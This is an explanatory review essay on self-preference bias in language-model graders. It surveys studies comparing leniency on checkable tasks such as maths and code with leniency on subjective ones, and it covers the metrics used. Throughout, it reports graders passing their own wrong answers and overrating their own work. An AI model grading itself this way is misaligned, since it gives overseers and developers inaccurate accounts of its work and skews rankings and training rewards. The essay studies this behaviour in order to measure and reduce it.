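# Do AI graders favour their own answers more when correctness is open to interpretation?

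## Language models as graders, and what makes a task checkable

A large language model can grade text as well as write it. Given a question, an answer and instructions, it returns a verdict that a program can read. Developers use models this way because human graders are slow and expensive, and because no simple automatic comparison works for a summary or a piece of advice. A *grader* is a language model that scores or compares answers (researchers also write "judge" or "evaluator"), and a *generator* is the model that wrote them. Often one model does both, and its grades may then show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate its own answers above those of others, whether or not they are better. The question is whether a model gives its own answers more undeserved credit when quality is a matter of judgement than when someone can check the answer.

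### How a model grades

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In direct scoring, it sees one answer and gives it a number. In rubric grading, it judges the answer against each item in a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no criteria that the answer should meet. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used all three methods on the same material in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. For rubric grading, they showed the grader a conversation and a criterion such as "The sentence is all in lowercase", and told it to answer true or false. For direct scoring, they told it to give the fraction of criteria met, such as "2/3".

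Each format has drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Single scores can miss small differences, and *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that context easily sways them when there is no reference answer. Rubrics split the decision into smaller ones, but somebody has to write the criteria.

Grades from language models decide many benchmark results. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, far more than doctors could mark for every new model. Models also grade work in progress. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes a coding agent that assesses its own work at the end of each stage before handing it to a separate grader. Developers also use grades as rewards in training, so errors in the grades affect what the model learns.

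When graders compare answers, they favour one partly for its place in the prompt, which researchers call position bias. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two answers were close in quality, and showed graders the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Later models still show this bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the order of news summaries of nearly equal length flipped between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of forced choices.

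Swapping the order of two summaries cannot change which is better, so a grader that changes its preference after the swap is wrong in at least one order. Careful experimenters therefore run every comparison twice, once in each order. Under the usual rule, which Zheng and colleagues adopted, an answer wins only if the grader prefers it both times, and anything else counts as a tie. Studies of self-preference need the swap because, if the grader's own answer always came first, a preference for the first position would look like a preference for its own answers. Rubric grading has some order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options and the order of the criteria shifted verdicts across six graders and four datasets.

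Zarei and colleagues suggest that when a grader must choose between two texts that differ little, it falls back on something irrelevant, such as their position. Their evidence is indirect, since the pairs whose verdict flipped when the order was swapped were hardly more alike than the pairs whose verdict did not. But by the same reasoning, authorship could plausibly influence close decisions too.

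### Three meanings of "checkable"

A *verifiable task* is one whose answers a fixed procedure can mark right or wrong, for instance by matching a number or running tests. An *open-ended task* has no such procedure, so competent graders can disagree about quality. These are the two ends of a scale. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, applies the distinction to individual criteria. A few lines of code can check "logs are retained for twenty-four months" but not "the disclosure is adequate". Rhodes had four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) sort 832 criteria into these two kinds, and the sorting was reliable at the ends of the scale but not in the middle. At the ends, the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92 to 0.99. On criteria from the EU AI Act and American financial regulation, kappa fell to between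 0.20 and 0.50. Rhodes attributes this drop to the models rather than the criteria, partly because the models' labels often changed when the wording did.

The scale does not measure difficulty, since a fixed check can be tedious to carry out and a matter of judgement can be obvious to anyone who reads the text. Questions from the same benchmark can also fall at different points on the scale. MT-bench, which Rhodes uses to represent the judgement end, includes both a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii and a question about the value of a cubic at x = 2.

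"Checkable" can mean that a right answer exists in principle. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) expresses this mathematically. For a prompt X and target output Y, the share of the uncertainty about Y that the prompt resolves is R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty in Y and I(X;Y) is the information X carries about it. The unresolved share is 1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u. The first term, δ_r, is uncertainty that further information could remove, as more tests can help a medical diagnosis. The second, δ_u, is uncertainty that nothing can remove, because it depends on taste or circumstance with no fixed value. A formal proof has neither, a factual question has only δ_r, and creative writing has some δ_u. A right answer exists in principle wherever δ_u is zero.

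The word can also mean that the experimenter has an answer key, such as a list of solutions or a suite of tests. Whether a task is checkable in this sense depends on the experiment rather than the question, since many questions have a right answer that nobody running the study knows.

"Checkable" can also mean that the grader can carry out the check with the material and tools it has. *OpenComputer* (2026) shows how much this can differ from having an answer key. On 120 tasks in computer applications, a hard-coded checker agreed with human verdicts on 113, while a model grader agreed with them on 95. The checker read the application's exact state, but the model had to work from selected steps and screenshots.

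In most experiments on "verifiable" tasks, the experimenter has an answer key that the grader can't see. The grader has to work without it, because a grader that could look up the answer or run the tests would make few mistakes, leaving little room for self-preference to appear. These experiments therefore measure how a model guesses at correctness when someone else can check the guess.

### Four hard cases

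| What the grader assesses | Does a right answer exist? | Does the experimenter hold a key? | Can the grader carry out the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Use no commas" | Yes | Yes, a line of code | Yes, by reading, with slips |
| Code, without running it | Yes, if the specification is complete | Usually, a test suite | Depends on the grader and the program |
| Factual claims in an essay | Yes, for most claims | Seldom | Only from memory or by search |
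| Tone of a medical reply | Only in clear cases | No, other opinions stand in | There is no fixed check |

The comma rule comes from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify. When Pombal and colleagues had twelve models mark IFEval criteria one at a time, the models agreed with the program on only 81% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to 91% (GPT-5) of verdicts. Some rules of this type are harder for a model than they look. A word limit is as objective as a ban on commas, since the experimenters can check it with a word counter. But when Zarei and colleagues asked four models to write summaries of a set length without a word counter, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 7% to 60%.

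The standard experiment on "verifiable" tasks has models grade code by reading it without running it, and their ability to do this varies widely. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, gave eight models a description and a function, but not the tests. The best grader, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong implementations. Pombal and colleagues asked models whether programs would pass particular unit tests, and accuracy ranged from 46% for Gemma 3 4B to 97% for GPT-5. By November 2026, current models could grade most short programs correctly by reading them. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs with planted bugs and on correct programs. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted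 about 1% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. With a more detailed prompt, adding the results of running the specification's examples lowered false rejections by only 1.5 percentage points. These programs were simpler than those of Crupi and colleagues, so comparing the two studies' error rates does not directly measure progress. The results do show that whether a task is verifiable depends on the grader as well as the task, and that the answer can change as new models appear.

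Farrag's study also shows that the answer key can be wrong. In the version of one widely used benchmark released with an earlier study, the tests were defined but never called, so 252 buggy programs "passed". Later counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed Farrag's audit, and correcting the labels lowered the false-rejection rate from 10.6% to 3.7%. Crupi and colleagues found nine Java problems whose tests an empty function could pass. If a faulty key marks a model's correct program as wrong, the model's justified approval of that program is counted as self-preference bias.

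An essay contains facts that can be checked, such as dates and figures, and an argument whose quality is a matter of judgement. A single overall score combines the two. Zheng and colleagues concede that their own measure combined accuracy, relevance and creativity in this way. A rubric can score the factual claims separately, but a grader without a search tool must check them against its own memory, and if the grader also wrote the essay, the errors came from that same memory.

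The medical reply is different again, because it may clearly meet some criteria and only arguably meet others. It is close to a matter of fact whether the reply mentions the stomach trouble that iron tablets can cause, but its tone is a matter of judgement, and there is no answer key. Pombal and colleagues therefore used a majority vote of five models as their *reference verdict*, the judgement with which they compared each grader. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) likewise compares the rank a grader gives its own medical answer with the ranks that outside graders give it. A panel of models is a weaker standard than a test run, since its members may share a fault. On IFEval criteria that every generator had failed, the five panel members agreed more than chance would predict about which to pass, so they were making the same mistakes.

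Rewriting the criteria can make a task easier to check. For web design, Anthropic replaced "is this design good?" with four criteria, one of which penalised stock components and purple gradients over white cards. A grader can spot a purple gradient, but whether a page without one is original is still a matter of taste.

### Where the question came from

The question dates from the first systematic study of model graders. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 with those of human experts on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of the comparisons that neither called a tie, slightly above the 81% agreement among the experts. Zheng and colleagues also tested whether each model favoured its own answers, which they called "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared how often each model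 won under its own grading and under human grading. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 graded and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 graded, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

They declined to call this a finding because they had little data, the differences were small, and the graders also favoured some other models. A win rate also cannot distinguish a grader that rightly prefers its own better answer from one that prefers its own worse answer. A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

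The same study found an early sign that graders can make mistakes even when a question has a right answer. GPT-4 graded answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading had misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and included its solution in the grading prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

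### The hypothesis

Practitioners now often assume that AI graders favour their own work more on subjective tasks. Anthropic reports in its post that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, and that the problem is "particularly pronounced for subjective tasks like design". This is an engineer's observation, made without measurements, and according to the post agents also show poor judgement on verifiable tasks.

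Put precisely, the hypothesis is that, for the same grader, undeserved leniency towards its own answers rises as checkability falls. "Undeserved" needs a baseline, because some graders are generous to everybody. The natural one is a *matched control*, an equally wrong or inferior answer by another model, graded in place of the grader's own. With rubrics, the quantity of interest is then

excess leniency = (false-pass rate on its own answers) − (false-pass rate on matched answers by others),

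where a *false pass* is a verdict that an answer meets a criterion it in fact fails. On open-ended tasks the reference verdict has to decide what counts as a failure, so the estimate is only as good as the panel or the human labels behind it.

Some researchers, including Pombal and colleagues, divide the two rates instead of subtracting them, and this choice can reverse the answer. Suppose a grader passes 2% of its own failing programs and 0.5% of other models', while on questions of tone it passes 30% of its own failing answers and 20% of other models'. From programs to tone, the difference rises from 1.5 to 10 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. The difference is the better guide to how many bad answers pass because of authorship, and the ratio to how strongly authorship skews the errors a grader makes.

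The evidence would count against the hypothesis if a grader's excess preference for its own answers stayed level or shrank when the same grader moved from criteria with a fixed check to criteria without one. It would also count against it if the excess rose only because the open-ended questions were harder, and the rise disappeared when comparing questions of equal difficulty. If a grader became more lenient towards every author on open-ended tasks, that would not support the hypothesis.

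Either the grader's ability to check an answer or the mere existence of a right answer could limit self-preference. If the grader's ability matters, it should show about as much self-preference on a long program that it can only read as on an essay, and giving it the test results should remove most of the excess. If the existence of a right answer is enough, the grader should show less self-preference on code than on essays even when it cannot run the code. Comparing maths problems with chat replies cannot separate these two explanations, because the tasks differ in both respects.

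## Favouring one's own answer when there is a right answer

A model's preference for its own answers is not by itself evidence of bias, because a strong model's answers are often better. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had GPT-5 compare its own solutions to short Python problems with DeepSeek-V3's, without telling it who had written which. GPT-5 chose its own solution in 70.9% of pairs, but the other two graders chose GPT-5's solution about as often. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written neither, chose it in 70.5% of the same pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 chose it over its own in 71.8%.

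An answer key lets researchers check whether a grader was right to choose its own answer. Zheng and colleagues could not check this with win rates.

### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a grader's preference for its own answer *legitimate self-preference* when that answer is in fact better than the other, and *harmful self-preference* when it is worse. On a task with an answer key, the grader's own answer is better if it is right and the other is wrong.

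They use three measures. For one grader and one opponent who both answer N questions, let S be the number of questions on which the grader prefers its own answer. Let A be the number on which only the grader's answer is right, and a the number of those on which it prefers its own. Let B be the number on which only the opponent's answer is right, and b the number of those on which the grader still prefers its own. Then

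self-preference ratio = S / N

legitimate share = a / (a + b)

harmful self-preference propensity = b / B

The self-preference ratio is how often the grader picks its own answer, for whatever reason. The legitimate share is the fraction of the grader's votes for itself that were correct, counting only questions where exactly one answer is right. The harmful propensity is how often the grader picked its own answer on questions that it got wrong and the opponent got right. With several opponents, Chen and colleagues average the results, weighting each opponent equally.

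Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Which answer is right? | Questions | Grader prefers its own | Grader prefers the opponent's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the grader's | 40 | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the opponent's | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 35 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Neither | 15 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The grader prefers its own answer 36 + 6 + 10 + 8 = 60 times, so its self-preference ratio is 60%. Its legitimate share is 36 / (36 + 6), or about 86%, so most of its votes for itself are correct. But its harmful propensity is 6 / 10, or 60%, so it usually prefers its own answer even when that answer is wrong.

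The legitimate share depends heavily on how good the model is at the task. If the grader ignored the answers and always voted for itself, its legitimate share would be 40 / 50, or 80%, hardly lower than before, but its harmful propensity would rise to 100%. A high legitimate share is therefore weak evidence that a grader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Measures that pool right and wrong answers can also hide a bias. For single programs, Crupi and colleagues score the grader's verdict and the test result as 0 or 1, subtract the result from the verdict, and call the average difference the "bias coefficient". A positive value means the grader overrates the programs. But opposite mistakes cancel out, so a grader that passes ten broken programs and fails ten working ones scores zero.

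### Eleven graders on maths, facts and code

Chen and colleagues tested eleven graders from three families, all released in 2024: five sizes of Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters), four Llama 3 models (3 to 70 billion) and two Gemma 2 models (9 and 27 billion). Each grader compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, most of them weak, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, but also including GPT-4o. Keeping the opponents fixed matters because a grader that faces weaker opponents will rightly prefer its own answers more often.

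The questions came from three benchmarks with answer keys. MATH500 has 500 competition-style maths problems with answers that a program can match. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and the researchers sampled 1,000 of them. MBPP+ has short Python tasks with test suites. The graders saw two unsigned answers and, without reasoning first, replied with a single letter for the first answer, the second or a tie. They judged every pair in both orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other counted as a win, and different winners in the two orders counted as a tie. The researchers calculated accuracy, the legitimate share and the harmful propensity using only pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

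Models that were better at a task were also better at grading it. The correlation between task accuracy and grading accuracy was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. Better models also favoured their own answers more, with correlations of 0.801, 0.817 and 0.771 in the same order. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better. For the two strongest graders, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, about 95% to 97% of their votes for themselves were correct on MATH500, and between 81% and 89% on the other two benchmarks. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share was only 52% on MATH500 and 33% on MMLU.

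Part of the link between solving and grading comes from the study design, though, because one answer in every pair was the grader's own. A grader that always picked its own answer would be right whenever that answer was right, so its grading accuracy would rise with its task accuracy even if it could not grade at all.

The legitimate share also depends on the opponents. Against GPT-4o, a strong opponent, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 87% on MATH500, but only 45% on MMLU and 40% on MBPP+, so most of its votes for itself on facts and code were wrong. If Chen and colleagues had chosen seven opponents as strong as GPT-4o, it would have been much harder to conclude that such votes were mostly legitimate.

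### Fewer errors, but a stronger preference for them

When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it preferred its own answer in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. This rate, called the harmful propensity, tended to be higher among the eleven graders with higher task accuracy. The relationship was clear on MATH500 and MMLU but weak on MBPP+.

This is compatible with a legitimate share of 97%. Suppose the grader in the invented example improves, so that only its own answer is right on 57 questions and only the opponent's is right on 3, and it now votes for itself on all 60. Its legitimate share rises from 86% to 95%, and its harmful propensity from 60% to 100%. The number of harmful choices falls from six to three, because it has fewer wrong answers of its own to prefer. A developer who wants an accurate ranking of models will care mostly about the number of harmful choices.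 The propensity matters more to someone who hopes a strong model will catch its own rare mistakes.

The trend is less uniform than the correlation suggests. These are the harmful propensities that Chen and colleagues report for the smallest and largest grader of each family:

| Grader | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
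| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

Only Qwen2.5 shows a clear rise on all three benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B is far better at maths than Llama-3.2-3B, but the two models preferred their own wrong answers on MATH500 about equally often.

The 86% also rests on few cases, because a strong model is seldom wrong where a weak one is right. It is an unweighted average of 100% against each of the five weaker opponents, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Against Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B graded 98.8% of the decisive pairs correctly. Since it never sided with Mistral-7B when Mistral-7B was right, there can have been at most six such problems among the 500, yet they count as much in the average as the larger set of errors against GPT-4o. The published tables also give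 Qwen2.5-72B both a legitimate share of 100% and a harmful propensity of 100% against Phi-3.5. The two measures probably come from different runs, since a single harmful choice would pull the share below 100%. The MMLU figure rests on a larger sample of questions, but it too varies with the opponent, from 21% against GPT-4o to 100% against Llama-3.2-1B.

Chen and colleagues interpret the high propensity as overconfidence and warn that strong graders could dismiss better answers from other models. They also compare it with the overall self-preference ratio, which was 55% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. I am wary of that comparison because the overall ratio includes all pairs where both answers were right and a tie was the natural verdict.

 

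The more serious gap is the lack of a matched control. Each grader compared its own answers with an opponent's, but never two answers by other models. Mistral-7B's correct solutions may have looked worse than Qwen2.5-72B's wrong ones, with clumsier working or a messier layout, and an outside grader might have made the same choice. Showing that authorship mattered would require measuring how often Qwen2.5-72B prefers another strong model's wrong answer to Mistral-7B's right one.

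Later work also draws this distinction, sometimes in different terms. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) calls the two kinds "harmless" and "harmful", and applies the distinction to somewhat newer graders, including two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-V3.

### A model's own errors against other models' errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control. It tested six open vision-language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, on questions about medical images from five datasets with reference answers. Each model graded wrong answers from all six models, including its own, one at a time in a fresh conversation, without being told which model had written them.

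Raw acceptance rates could mislead, because some graders accept almost anything and some models make unusually convincing mistakes. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the grader's general leniency, for how easily each generator's errors pass, and for whether the grader is judging its own answer. All six graders were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. At those ratios, a grader that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

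Jin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models grade their own answers too leniently on questions with a right answer. This can happen without the grader recognising its own writing. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, the new answer matched or was compatible with the wrong one in 79% of cases. A model that misreads a scan while answering will often misread it again while grading, and so accept its own wrong answer.

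*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in text-only models. The study tested 37 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 lines on nine benchmarks with checkable answers, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The graders saw one solution at a time and reasoned before calling it correct or incorrect. Among the 21 models with post-training, those better at solving problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept a wrong solution from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept one from another family. This resembles the rise in harmful propensity that Chen and colleagues found, although here the graders had no opponent's answer to compare.

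Lu and colleagues found that graders also accepted more wrong answers from other models whose solutions resembled their own, even when the models came from different families. Grading helped most on maths problems and logic puzzles, where checking a solution can take less work than finding it, and least on factual questions, where checking takes the same knowledge as answering. But a model's verdicts on its own solutions were of little use for picking out the correct ones on any of the nine benchmarks, including those for maths and logic.

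Tests of stronger models give more mixed results. *Hard2Verify* (2025) took 200 solutions to difficult maths problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and had human annotators label each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. The three models then graded the steps. Gemini was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, probably because those errors were hard to spot, since GPT-5 also missed more errors in Gemini's solutions than in anyone else's, including its own. Claude marked nearly every step as correct, regardless of which model had written it. GPT-5 and Gemini accepted correct steps more often when they had written them. Gemini, for example, accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. Rejecting other models' correct work can distort a ranking as much as overlooking one's own mistakes, but a measure that counts only accepted errors would not detect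 it.

On short programs, Barkhordar and Thapa found almost no self-preference. They compared four pairs of models drawn from GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For each pair, the two models and a neutral third model judged the pair's solutions in the same order, with instructions to put correctness first and disregard comments and formatting. If both models in a pair choose one model's solutions equally often, neither is favouring itself relative to the other. The only clear exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 against DeepSeek-V3. Haiku chose its own solution in 75.2% of comparisons, while Gemini, the neutral judge, chose Haiku's in 63.4% and DeepSeek did so in 64.2%.

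Much of that gap came from Haiku's preference for documented code. Its own solutions nearly always had a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, and it tended to prefer documented code by other models too. When Barkhordar and Thapa stripped the docstrings, comments and type hints and replaced the local variable names, Haiku's excess preference fell from 11.8 percentage points to −1.1. In 228 of the 254 original pairs, the two solutions either both passed the tests or both failed, and the effect was just as large among these. Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key can leave most comparisons to the grader's taste, because the two answers often get the same result.

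These results are mixed, and the studies differ in format and models. The evidence that graders are lenient towards their own answers is strongest when they judge single wrong answers and when the models are small. Even then, the difficulty of a question may cause both the wrong answer and the wrong verdict. Because of this objection, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran the tests of Chen and colleagues with an added baseline.

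### The same error in one's own reply and in someone else's

In all these experiments, a model's own errors differ from other models' errors in content as well as authorship. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, held the content fixed by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then letting the model continue. In the simplest case, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge cannot be the reason.

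The errors came in three sets of increasing realism. The first had 286 trivial questions like the sum above. The second had 1,313 school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning mistake, and the third had 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes from earlier model-written solutions. Tsui measured how often the model still reached the right final answer, and defined

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

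A blind spot of 0 means the location of the error made no difference, and 1 means the model never recovered from an error in its own reply. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recovered from 65.2% of the school maths errors in the user's message and from 1.9% of those in its own reply, a blind spot of 0.97.

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On the school maths problems, average accuracy was 88.1% when the user made the mistake and 18.3% when the model appeared to have made it. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot of 41.4%, but even on the trivial questions it recovered from 99.7% of the user's errors and only 42.7% of its own. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative.

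Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data. In five common datasets for training non-reasoning models, the typical example contained no words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89%. Tsui also found a pattern in the internal activity of two small models that distinguishes an error in the model's reply from one in the user's message. Subtracting this pattern while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on the school maths problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. These interventions supplied no new mathematical facts about the problems, which supports Tsui's view that the models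 already had the ability to correct their errors but were not using it.

The headline number is limited evidence about grading, because nobody asked the models to judge whether a statement was correct. A model is expected to respond when a user says something wrong, but after a wrong statement in its own reply it would normally carry on or stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the statement from the effect of where it appeared in the conversation. The models also had not written most of these errors themselves.

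Tsui therefore also took actual errors made by three small models and presented them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, so changing the speaker made only a small difference for these errors. Some of the remaining failures may have been oversights, but many probably occurred because the model lacked the knowledge to correct the error, just as the medical graders in Jin and colleagues' study kept arriving at the same wrong answer.

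### From right answers to matters of taste

Chen and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to subjective tasks. They suggest that self-preference comes from properties of the model that stay the same whatever the task, such as a tendency to assign higher probability to text in a familiar style, or side effects of the training that makes the model helpful. They add that many subjective tasks have checkable parts, such as the facts and logic of a persuasive essay.

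The first argument holds only if those properties caused the self-preference on maths and facts, which the experiment did not test. A grader that repeats its own mistake will prefer its own wrong answer even if style has no effect on its grading. If repeated mistakes explain most of the harmful propensity on MATH500, we can infer little from that figure about how the same model would grade two poems, where there may be no mistake to repeat.

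Self-preference could still persist on subjective tasks, through shared taste instead of shared error. A model that likes documented code will write it and then reward it, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and a model that likes ornate openings could do the same with essays. It is less clear whether this would be harmful, since that requires a reference verdict on which taste is better.

The second argument is sound for the parts of an essay that have a right answer, since a model that overlooks its own factual errors in a quiz will probably overlook them in an essay too. But we can't infer from this how the model grades the rest of the essay.

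Neither argument is enough to predict whether self-preference is stronger on subjective tasks. A grader's fixed preference for familiar text might decide more verdicts when there is no right answer to outweigh it, which would make self-preference stronger. But if most self-preference on checkable tasks comes from graders repeating their own mistakes, it could equally be weaker on subjective tasks.

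## Favouring one's own answer when quality is a matter of judgement

An answer key can show that a grader has preferred its own wrong answer to a maths problem, but there is no such key for comparing two travel blog posts about Hawaii. A grader that prefers its own post may have a consistent taste, like Claude Haiku 4.5's for documented code, and would favour a similar post by any other author just as strongly. Its rankings can then mislead people who don't share that taste, but they don't depend on who wrote each post.

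An experimenter can call the preference a bias only if the grader's judgements differ from some standard. Researchers have used human judgements, other models' judgements, and the grader's own judgement of the same text under a different author's name.

Human judgements are the natural choice when people will read the answers, but people disagree about open-ended work too. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained annotators rate every answer. Their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect, and was about 0.15 for conciseness and for soundness of reasoning. If annotators miss a real difference in quality that the grader detects, the grader's justified preference counts as bias. Human ratings are also expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated that three ratings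 for each of 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, and paid $78 for scores from two models instead.

A panel of models is a cheap way to check a grader for bias, but it will hide the bias if its members share the grader's preferences, and make a fair grader look biased if they share different ones. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel of four open models with two human annotators on the items where the humans agreed. The panel matched the humans on 57.1% of these items, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them on 42.1%.

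Self-preference can be tested without an outside opinion of an answer's quality by changing only the stated author. The text stays the same, so a systematic change in the mark must come from the label. This is the cleanest test of whether authorship itself affects the mark, but it measures only the grader's response to the label, which ordinary grading doesn't include. It would miss a grader's preference for its own phrasing if the grader didn't recognise that phrasing as its own.

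### Measuring against human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers that nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave to 596 prompts. Three were Claude models, and two each came from the GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Some prompts were general questions and requests, and others were articles to summarise. Annotators and all nine models rated the answers on six qualities, including helpfulness, completeness and logical correctness.

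A direct comparison of the two sets of scores would mislead, since a grader may be more generous than people towards everyone. The researchers therefore fitted a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to a score:

grader's score = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j·[own answer] + λ_F·[same family] + η_d + error

Here S is the average human score, δ_j is how generous grader j is overall, and β_j is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The constant α applies to all scores, and η_d adjusts for the quality being rated. Each bracket equals 1 when the description inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and "same family" excludes the grader itself. γ_j is the bonus a grader gives its own answers over equally good answers by unrelated models. In the paper's simplified example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65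 if the grader did.

The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source. The GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral graders did not. The bonuses were only around 0.02, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and a difference of that size was enough to matter when comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o.

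Two breakdowns of the results conflict on whether graders favour themselves more when answers are harder to check. Most graders favoured themselves more on open-ended questions than on summaries, where the source text limits what a good answer can contain. But the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves an unusually large bonus for logical correctness, the quality closest to having a right answer. Spiliopoulou and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap between questions and summaries. The summarisation datasets are older, so the graders may have been trained on them and learned to prefer the reference texts.

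The human score, S, is the weak point because the annotators gave most answers high marks, so S varies little and cannot capture every real difference in quality. If GPT-4o's answers were better in ways the annotators missed, the estimate of γ would include that difference. Replacing the human scores with scores from another model family gave similar results. That makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because models from different families can favour the same qualities even when people do not.

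### Subtracting a panel's verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a panel as their main standard. (Zhi-Yuan Chen, the lead author, is not the Chen who led the MATH500 study.) Their measure, the DBG score, is the difference between a biased judge and a "gold" one:

DBG = (share of wins the grader gives its own answers) − (share of wins the panel gives them)

The DBG score is based on a simple model of choice. Let δ be the true quality of the grader's answer minus that of its opponent's, and b the grader's bias towards itself. The grader prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score averages the difference between these two probabilities over all prompts, so it is positive whenever b is.

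The DBG score depends on the opponent as well as on the bias b, so equal scores don't necessarily mean equal bias. For example, a bias of 0.4 raises 50% to about 60%, but raises 90% only to 93%.

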